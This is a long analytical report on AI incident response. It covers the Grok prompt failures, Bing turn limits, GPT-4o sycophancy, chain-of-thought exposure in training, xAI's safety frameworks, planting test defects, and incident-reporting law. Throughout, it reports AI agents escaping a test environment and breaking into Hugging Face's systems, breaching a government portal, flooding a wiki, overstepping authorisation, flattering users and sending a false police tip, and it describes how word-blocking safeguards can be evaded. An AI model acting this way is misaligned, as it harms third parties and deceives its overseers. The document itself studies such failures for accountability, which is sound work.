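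Hindsight is another problem. People study Challenger because it ended in disaster, but many organisations tolerate small deviations for years without one, and nobody has counted those organisations. The NRC describes one such case. In 1988, staff at a plant saw cracks in a flexible coupling on an emergency generator and did not write a report. Twenty years later, cracking made a generator vibrate so severely during a test that the plant took it out of service. Other generators had similar cracks, and the plant declared one of them inoperable too. The case supports Vaughan's account of how people come to ignore a warning sign, but it doesn't show how often the result is a catastrophe.

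### Whether minor incidents are warnings

*If we can’t control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?*, a post by 80,000 Hours about its video, makes the strongest claim for the Grok incident, arguing that it may be one of the best warnings people get before something goes wrong that a company can't quickly patch. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) In the video, the presenter worries that AI agents able to act in the world will be just as vulnerable to accidental prompt changes and to people trying to manipulate them.

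The worry about accidental changes is well founded if a company uses the same change control for its agents as for its chatbot. The prediction that much worse is to come needs other evidence, such as how fast AI is improving and whether competition discourages caution. The video discusses both, but the return of old instructions to Grok's prompt is not evidence about either.

One reply is that developers are right to spend less time testing for small harms. A team with 100 days for testing might reasonably spend 90 of them on risks that could kill thousands of people. Even well-run developers will therefore have gaps in their tests for minor faults, and finding such a gap is weak evidence of how they handle grave risks.

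A repeated mistake at Anthropic both supports this reply and shows its limits. If the system that assigns rewards in training has access to a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, that reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to the model's intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. A separate, earlier error had exposed it in under 0.01% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6.

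Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues in its post that mistakes of this kind could be fatal with more powerful systems. But it concedes that Anthropic did not rely much on the reasoning in its safety case and probably takes more care over its central safeguards. This is a good reason not to judge all of Anthropic's safety work by these errors.

It is a weaker excuse for the errors themselves. Redwood guesses that building a process to catch most of them would have taken a couple of person-weeks, and that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. If that error affected 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random ones would include no examples is about one in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an example of the smaller error.

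Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* later reported that OpenAI had also made it in some of the training for its recent models. The mistake is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is less careful than OpenAI, but better evidence that AI developers in general have trouble controlling their training.

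Developers who are setting priorities can reasonably test less for small harms, but they should not weaken a control that also protects against serious ones. The effort they put into a shared control should match the worst risk that depends on it. For example, change control for Grok's prompt protects every safety instruction in the prompt, as well as helping to prevent silly answers about baseball.

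Another reply is that users hunt for bad outputs. The 80,000 Hours video also supports this. The account that introduced the name MechaHitler had been posting for years about bringing back Tay, Microsoft's failed 2016 chatbot. On July 8, Grok would praise Hitler in one post and call him a genocidal monster in the next, and people mostly shared the praise, so screenshots from that day are poor evidence of how Grok responded to ordinary users. This selection doesn't weaken the finding about change control, because the old instructions were in the prompt before users began competing for the worst reply.

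Embarrassment is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Grok's failures became famous because it posts in public and its replies were easy to quote. A faulty test for weapons risks would produce no screenshots. News coverage would therefore make a developer with a rude chatbot and excellent weapons-risk tests look more dangerous than one with a polite chatbot and no such tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in the video that today's systems misbehave in glaring ways and that this is still "easy mode". If he is right, the absence of embarrassing incidents will become even less reassuring as failures become harder to see, and reviewers will have to inspect the shared controls at companies without such incidents too.

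## Checking that the process was repaired

A weak shared control stays weak until somebody repairs it, and an announcement of a fix doesn't establish that anybody has. A corrective action is a change that a developer makes after an incident to stop it, or others like it, from happening again. A reviewer can judge one by asking four questions:

- Does it address the check that failed?
- Would it have stopped the original event?
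- Would it stop a variant of the event?
- Can an outsider see that the developer did it?

In May 2025, xAI removed the paragraph about South Africa from Grok's prompt. This ended the off-topic replies but did not change the review process that had failed. xAI then promised extra checks on employees' edits to the prompt, which did address that process and would probably have stopped the original edit. But those checks could not stop a variant of the failure in July, when a code update changed the prompt without any employee having to edit it.

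A reviewer can look for variants of the incident by altering one feature at a time, such as who makes the change, which software it passes through, or the subject, language or length of the conversation.

Developers can often settle by experiment whether a repaired process would catch the original failure and variants of it. For example, if OpenAI kept HH, its withdrawn GPT-4o update, staff could submit it for launch under another name and see whether the current checks stop it. They could then submit versions that flatter people only in long conversations, or only about their politics.

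### Microsoft's turn limits

Microsoft blamed some of Bing's failures on chats that reached 15 questions, and its limit of five turns a session would have prevented those. But the limit only restricted the product and didn't change the tests that had missed the fault. Microsoft soon began to relax the limit (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*) and raised it to 30 turns in June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

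| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 8 | 120 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft justified the first increase by saying that it would suit the way most people used the chat. For the March 8 increase, Yusuf Mehdi cited engineers' "steady progress with quality of experience" (Digital Trends, 2023). Neither reason includes a measured rate of hostile replies. By June the limit was 30 questions, twice the number at which Microsoft had located the trouble, so it no longer offered much protection. If the chatbot was no longer giving hostile replies in long sessions, some other change was responsible. A reviewer should ask how often it gave hostile replies at 10, 20 and 30 turns before each increase.

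The limit also changed once by accident. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* quotes Mikhail Parakhin apologising for a "regression" that had cut the session limit from eight turns to six. If anything, this mistake made the product safer, but a similar one could have removed the limit, so a safeguard added in a hurry needs change control as much as the product does.

In its April 2023 account, Microsoft also said that red-team testers from different regions and backgrounds were now attacking Bing continuously, and that it was adding newly discovered problems to its measurements. It had extended its page for reporting concerns to cover the chatbot's output, and operations staff reviewed the reports. These changes address the checks that failed, including the route that Deepa Gupta's complaint should have taken. However, Microsoft did not say how long its simulated conversations were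 or give any results from them, so an outsider can't tell whether the simulations would catch a chatbot that turns hostile at turn 20.

None of this would prevent another trial like the one in India. Preventing one would require software that blocks the deployment of any model without the joint safety board's recorded approval, and the Beijing researchers' mistake in April 2024 suggests that Microsoft had not yet built such a block for every deployment route. Microsoft has replaced the original limit with a much looser one, described better tests without showing their results, and left the state of the board's controls unclear.

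### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

OpenAI's promises are more specific than Microsoft's, and most of them address the checks that failed.

The best evidence concerns sycophancy. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it left ChatGPT in February 2026. Later models therefore scored lower, and outside researchers also found that GPT-5 encouraged delusions and flattered users much less often. Working tests would produce this improvement, but better training could too, even if a bad test result still couldn't stop a launch.

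OpenAI's promise to treat flattery as a reason to block a release didn't cover models that were already live. The company had meant to retire GPT-4o, its most flattering model, when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it available for another six months. ChatGPT users could therefore keep using it for nine months after OpenAI made the promise.

OpenAI also revised its written rules, the Model Spec, in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Sycophantic models tend to agree with such premises. But a written rule against sycophancy had not prevented it in April 2025.

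A later case is a better example of turning an incident into a test. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The older model's failures matter because they show that the test can detect the fault. OpenAI could show that its sycophancy tests detect flattery by running HH through them and publishing the score.

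A good score means less if the model was trained on similar tasks, because it can learn to pass a familiar kind of test while keeping the underlying fault. OpenAI was therefore right to clarify, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training.

The promise that behaviour problems can block a launch is harder to check and remains unverified, because outsiders see the launches that go ahead but usually don't hear about those a tester stopped. OpenAI has halted at least one rollout over safety concerns, but that supports the promise only if the concerns were about the model's behaviour.

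OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before launch, but only "in some cases". A launch without one therefore doesn't break the promise. Volunteers might also be a poor check on flattery, since people who sign up to try a new chatbot may enjoy it for the same reasons as the users in the A/B test. They would be more useful if OpenAI asked them to look for specific faults.

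OpenAI partly kept its promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. On May 28, 2026, it announced one such update, which made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers "more natural in everyday conversations" and better paced. In the release note, OpenAI warned that users would lose canvas, a tool for editing text and code, but it listed no known limitations of the new style, so readers can't tell from the note whether the more natural version also agrees with people more.

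### xAI's safety frameworks

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. In August it published a model card, a report on the model's tests, and a *Risk Management Framework*.

In that framework, xAI (2025) lists safety training, filters and system prompts as its safeguards against people using Grok to help build weapons of mass destruction. This partly shows how far the failures of May and July reach, because xAI was relying on the prompt to enforce its policy of refusing dangerous requests. Yet the framework describes no review of prompt changes. xAI may have an internal rule requiring one, but as a public corrective action the framework does not address the check that failed.

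*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, criticizes the framework on other grounds. It mainly objects to xAI's threshold for the risk of losing control of a model, which is a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. The test checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo and has to say whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The post rightly argues that a model with hidden goals could answer such questions honestly in order to be released, and that the threshold would be far too lenient even if the test were relevant.

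The blog also reports that, when tested a week after xAI claimed to have introduced the safeguards, Grok 4 still complied with a request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It later refused, and some quick tests suggested that xAI was now blocking certain words. One person's informal test can't show how often the safeguards failed, but a safeguard against chemical weapons should stop such a direct request. Blocking particular words would stop the original request but probably miss a rewording of it.

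xAI (2025) replaced the document in December with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. It added periodic audits, reviews of how well safeguards work before a release, and a commitment to update the framework "in response to incidents". xAI (2026) revised it again from June 30, 2026. The company now says it will investigate the causes of critical incidents and that a serious incident may trigger a new evaluation, though it still says only that it "may" perform a post-mortem.

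The June version also replaces the numerical thresholds with a requirement that risks be "acceptable". The 2025 versions set a maximum for dishonesty and said that Grok should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The dishonesty limit was poor, but an outsider with the right questions could have caught xAI breaking the limit on restricted answers. Nobody outside xAI can test whether the company finds a risk acceptable. The new version still lists the system prompt as a safeguard without describing how xAI reviews changes to it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade.

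### The image scandal and the question of launch checks

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The incident has a harm score of 3 and is not a low-harm incident.

It bears on the broader claim that the company checks a new feature before the public can use it. It is not evidence that another stray instruction had entered the prompt. Vergnolle cites reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, that team could hardly have provided the round-the-clock monitoring xAI promised in May, though another team might have.

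The European Commission opened an investigation into X on January 26, 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's features before deploying them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

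The omission from the reports would matter less if Grok were a separate service. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. That seems right, because Grok replies to users inside X. X could still have written a separate, unpublished assessment, which the Commission would need to see. The case was still undecided on December 3, 2026.

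Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a similar investigation on January 12. Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but said it still wanted to know "what went wrong and what's being done to fix it". This was sensible, because blocking a harmful request doesn't explain whether the feature had launch checks or, if it did, how it passed them.

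Later reports suggest that the repair missed variants. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a WIRED investigation that found explicit fake images still on the Grok platform. xAI removed the images the reporters had found. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article did not give the date of the test.

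As of October 14, the British case was open and Ofcom had made no finding against X, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. During the investigation, it found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this at once. The fault was unrelated to Grok, and Ofcom found it because it had legal powers and had asked for the records.

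### When a quick patch is the right first step

A quick patch makes sense when a failure is still affecting people, the full repair will take longer, and staff can undo the patch if it makes things worse. OpenAI's edit to the system prompt, made before it withdrew HH, met these conditions.

A patch of this sort has its own risks because it is an urgent edit to a live prompt, the kind of change that went wrong at xAI. A second person should read it before it goes live, and staff should run the usual regression tests the next day. They should also save the faulty version and its logs before changing anything, or they may be unable to reproduce the failure.

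The developer then needs to name someone responsible for the patch, set a date for reviewing it, and decide what evidence would justify removing it. For a limit on chat length, the evidence might be that 1,000 simulated conversations at the proposed longer length produced no more hostile replies than short ones did. Finally, staff have to repair the check that let the fault through. Otherwise, the next fault of the same kind will reach users and need its own patch.

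### Why quiet months prove little

If a developer reports that nothing has gone wrong since the repair, the strength of that evidence depends on how many defective releases the checks were run on in that time. A sound release can't show whether the checks would have stopped a defective one.

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its checks miss fewer than 5% of defective releases. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the checks would catch *n* defective releases in a row with probability 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. The developer therefore needs to catch 59 defective releases in a row. If it prepares one release a month and one in five has a serious defect, that will take almost 25 years. If the checks miss one defective release along the way, the number needed rises to 93 in total.

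A shorter record can still rule out a very bad process. If half of all defects escaped, the chance of catching ten in a row would be about one in 1,000. Ten straight catches are good evidence that the checks have some effect, but they are also consistent with an escape rate as high as about 26%.

Most outsiders don't know when a developer's checks catch a defective release. They only notice that there has been no scandal. That could mean the developer prepared no defective releases, its checks caught them, or one went out and nobody noticed, like the Anthropic test in January 2026 that went undetected for seven months. Grok had eight fairly quiet weeks after xAI's promises of May 2025 before it praised Hitler.

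The same arithmetic applies to a perfect test score. A model that never oversteps in 59 independent trials could still do so up to 5% of the time, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean trials. OpenAI warns in the revised system card for GPT-6 Astra that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Planting known defects

A developer can create defects on purpose instead of waiting 25 years for 59 to occur. Someone outside the testing team prepares faulty versions of a model or prompt, keeps a sealed list of the faults, and submits the versions among the ordinary candidates. A separate block stops these versions from going live, even if the reviewers approve them. Afterwards the developer opens the list and counts how many of the faults the checks caught.

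In a hypothetical trial, a developer's checks catch 52 of 60 versions with planted defects, or 87%. They catch all 40 that give wrong answers in mathematics but only 12 of the 20 (60%) that flatter users, so the developer knows to improve the tests for flattery.

The result can also help estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose the same tests found six real cases of flattery. If real cases are as easy to find as planted ones, those six are about 60% of the total, so there were about ten, and about four are still undiscovered.

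That assumption is the method's main weakness. People can only plant faults they have thought of, and they may make them too obvious. Borrowing faults from other companies' incidents helps, and so does using real defective versions such as HH. The faults also have to differ from one another, because catching 59 slight variations on one fault shows little more than catching it once.

Reviewers may be unusually careful if they know a trial is under way. They also have less reason to approve a planted version than a real one that managers are eager to release. To make the trial realistic, the developer would therefore need to give the planted version excellent user ratings, like those of HH, and see whether anyone still stopped it. The developer should make up these ratings, because a real A/B test would expose people to a model it knows is faulty.

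A planted candidate goes through the official process, so it can't show whether someone could bypass that process. To test that, an authorised employee has to try to publish a harmless change without approval.

### What companies could publish

Developers have some good reasons to keep details private. xAI says it may redact its reports to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. A full description of a weapons filter would help people evade it, and a published test becomes much less useful if the questions end up in training data. Lawyers may also advise silence, since plaintiffs have quoted OpenAI's admissions about the April update in lawsuits against the company.

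These reasons for withholding information apply mostly to the content of tests and filters, and are much weaker for dates, totals and an outsider's opinion.

| What a developer could publish | What it would reveal | What could stay private |
|---|---|---|
| The number of launches and prompt changes that reviewers delayed or rejected | Whether the review ever stops anything | Details of unreleased products |
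| The share of planted defects caught, by type | Whether the tests work, and where they are weak | The defects themselves |
| The score of a withdrawn version on the new tests | Whether the repair would have stopped the original event | The test questions |
| An auditor's signed opinion | Whether the promised controls exist | The records the auditor read |
| A dated log of changes to policies and test reports | When a company weakened a promise or corrected a claim | Very little |

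*AI Lab Watch* suggested that xAI could back up its security claims by letting an auditor comment publicly without giving sensitive details, or by publishing redacted results of simulated break-ins. xAI already says it may give unredacted reports to vetted outside testers and government agencies. One of those testers or agencies could state publicly whether the software now blocks unreviewed changes to Grok's prompt.

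Outsiders can also grade the policies that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This exposes vague or missing commitments, but a company could raise its score by rewriting its policy without changing its practices.

Dated logs of changes to published documents take the least work and would prevent some confusion. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists the changes made after publication. xAI's model card for Grok 4 originally credited some of its outside testing to the UK AI Security Institute. According to AI Lab Watch, the institute's name was removed on August 21 or 22, 2025, but the card still listed August 20 as the date of its last update.

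## Deciding what must be recorded and reported

Developers choose which repairs to publish, but the law requires them to report some incidents. Few of these are low-harm, because the legal definitions mostly depend on deaths, injuries and other serious damage. If a check fails and nobody gets hurt, the public usually finds out only if the developer chooses to disclose it or an outsider discovers it.

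OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests which incidents get reported in practice. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The company reported this to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about an episode in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed the May episode and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

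OpenAI also didn't report what it calls the "wiki incident". Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Euractiv concluded that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

### The European rules

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

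- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

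The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law.

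A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. OpenAI could have done this in Australia, where one of its agents breached a government portal for Medicare statistics. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

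Article 73 probably has no systems to apply to yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the law firm Cooley summarises. Article 73 itself has applied since August 2, according to the current timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot would not normally be high-risk even then.

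Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

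The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". Developers that sign its safety chapter promise a first report within two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms it covers. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

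Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody was killed or injured. Fischer and Presta say it arguably did not, and note that the Commission's guidance counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed.

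Constantin reports that some lawyers also believe the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces, exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market. Neither exemption seems to cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic was already selling the model that sent it.

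### State laws in the United States

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such events, so the main duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
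- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

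New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. As amended, it uses California's definition. Fischer and Presta report that Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition, and that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met it.

| Rule | Deadline | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Applies, but the high-risk rules it depends on start in 2027 and 2028 |
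| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | In force and enforceable |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

### Broader definitions that impose no duty

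The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 for governments to adopt. Its definition of an "AI incident" covers harms similar to those in the EU's definition, but it counts any injury or harm to health and also includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are therefore hazards, as are failed checks that could plausibly have led to harm.

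The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and has a separate category, "issue", for harms that have not yet occurred. Submission is voluntary and most entries come from press reports, so a failure recorded only in a company's logs won't appear.

### The four cases under each definition

Only one of these four events, the Philadelphia tip, happened after the EU and Californian duties took effect. The table treats every rule as if it had been in force and had covered the model. The assumption about coverage may be wrong for California's SB 53, which applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 may all fall below that threshold.

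| Event | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2022–2023 | Probably not; distress, but no known serious harm to health | No; no injury or catastrophic risk | **Doubtful** as an incident, because distress may not count as harm to health; otherwise a hazard | Yes; alleged harm to users |
| Grok, July 2025 | **Doubtful**; depends on fundamental rights | No; offensive posts, but no known injury | Probably an incident; threatening posts about a named man and harm to Jewish communities | Yes; alleged harm |
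| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | **Doubtful**; yes if the update seriously harmed someone's health | No on the known facts | **Doubtful**; an incident if it harmed anyone's health, otherwise a hazard | Yes; alleged harm |
| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | No; nobody acted on the tip | No; no injury, and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls | Hazard; police could have acted on it | Probably, as a near harm; editors might call it an issue |

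The Grok posts are the hardest case under EU law. An offensive post is reportable only if somebody breached an obligation under EU law, such as a data protection duty toward a person Grok wrote about. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance would make only significant, large-scale interference with fundamental rights reportable. Grok posted many antisemitic remarks on a network with many European users, which supports reporting. But the European Commission (2025) wrote the draft for high-risk systems and excluded general-purpose models, so it is only a rough guide here.

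Whether the GPT-4o update counts as a reportable incident depends on evidence that nobody has published. A hospital admission caused by the update would probably make it a serious incident in the EU. In California, even a death might not make it reportable unless a regulator accepted that extreme flattery amounts to losing control of a model.

These deadlines also do little about slow detection. The 15 days in Article 73 start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never searches its logs may never have to report. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the tip, but it then told the Philadelphia police soon enough to meet such a deadline. It is also unclear when a large company becomes "aware". Deepa Gupta's complaint was on Microsoft's own forum in November 2022, but the executive in charge apparently hadn't heard of it.

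### The case for reporting failed checks

Aviation has long collected reports of events that hurt nobody. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

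Partly in response, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons with the industry. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Accidents have a separate, compulsory reporting system.

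AI developers could warn each other in the same way. Both Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to the system that assigns rewards in training. A confidential notice from the first company to find this error could have prompted others to check their own training. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who want developers to report all incidents and near misses, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be severe together.

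Aviation's protection for people who report incidents would be harder to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and a report about a chatbot that praised Hitler on a social network would identify xAI without naming it. Individual employees would be easier to protect. Managers may not know that an engineer published a prompt without review, and the engineer is more likely to admit it to a body that can't punish anyone.

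### Objections to wider reporting

A duty to report every failed check could produce more reports than reviewers can handle. McGregor and colleagues warned that editors would quickly be overwhelmed if they had to process every misidentification by a facial recognition system separately. They proposed classing an event as a "variant" if it has the same cause, system and kind of harm as a known incident. Hundreds of hateful Grok replies from one morning would be variants of one incident.

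Trivial reports can make serious ones hard to find. Suppose an authority receives 20,000 reports a year, of which 20 reveal a dangerous weakness, and its staff can read 2,000. If they choose at random, they will find about two of the 20. If each report instead carries an evidence score, and a high score flags 18 of the dangerous cases and 5% of the rest, staff can read all 1,017 flagged reports first and find those 18. The difficulty of finding serious reports is therefore a good reason to require a score, but a weaker reason to forbid trivial reports.

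Companies could game such a system by scoring their own failures too low, or by wording their safety claims so vaguely that no event could disprove them. In this example, staff would have time to read nearly 1,000 of the low-scoring reports to check the scores. Vague claims are harder to deal with, because a regulator would have to read them before the launch.

Legal exposure is a more serious obstacle. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) warns of fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and of possible civil claims. According to act legal, the Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a plaintiff could still use the facts in it. McGregor and colleagues suggest waiving penalties for companies that disclose an incident first and settle its classification later. The waiver should exclude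 deliberate violations, as aviation's does. Otherwise, a company could deliberately bypass a review and then report itself to avoid the penalty.

On balance, the law should require a report when a check against a severe risk fails or is bypassed, even if no harm follows. Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India would probably have qualified, because it apparently skipped a review that covered dangerous capabilities. Lesser failures, including the Philadelphia tip, would suit a confidential reporting scheme. For now, developers set their own rules. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which is voluntary.

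### What an internal record should hold

Whether or not an incident is reportable, the developer should keep a record that lets a later reviewer find the claim that failed. The most important entry is the one made at launch, when staff should write down the claims the release depends on and the conditions under which they hold, because afterwards they may be tempted to remember only the claims that survived. Each of the other entries covers a question that outsiders could not settle in one of the earlier cases.

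| What to keep | The question it would have answered |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and server settings behind each reply | Which model insulted Deepa Gupta in November 2022? |
| The assembled prompt before and after each change, with the approver's name | Did anyone review the code update that restored Grok's old instructions? |
| Testers' doubts in their own words, with dates | Did anyone warn OpenAI's managers specifically about flattery? |
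| Who received each warning, and when | Did reports from India reach the joint safety board? |
| What each search of the logs covered and looked for | Why did Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts apparently miss the tip? |

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording, for each action an AI agent takes, the evidence behind it, any signs of uncertainty at the time, and the rule that authorised it. If Anthropic had such a record for the tip, a reviewer could see whether an instruction permitted the model to submit the form or no rule covered doing so.

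The record needs separate times for when the failure started, when the first warning came, when staff understood the failure and when it ended. Sidhu and colleagues note that an "end date" can mean either the day a company fixed its system or the day the harm stopped, so the record should give both. It should mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and include the time zone.

The record should also include the saved copy of the faulty version. Under a related rule in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Recorded conversations can contain private information, so the developer should restrict who can read them and set a deletion date, but suspend deletion while an investigation is open.

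Staff should record why they did or did not report an incident, which definition they used, and what new fact would change that decision. For the GPT-4o update, that fact would be a serious injury linked to the days when the update was live.
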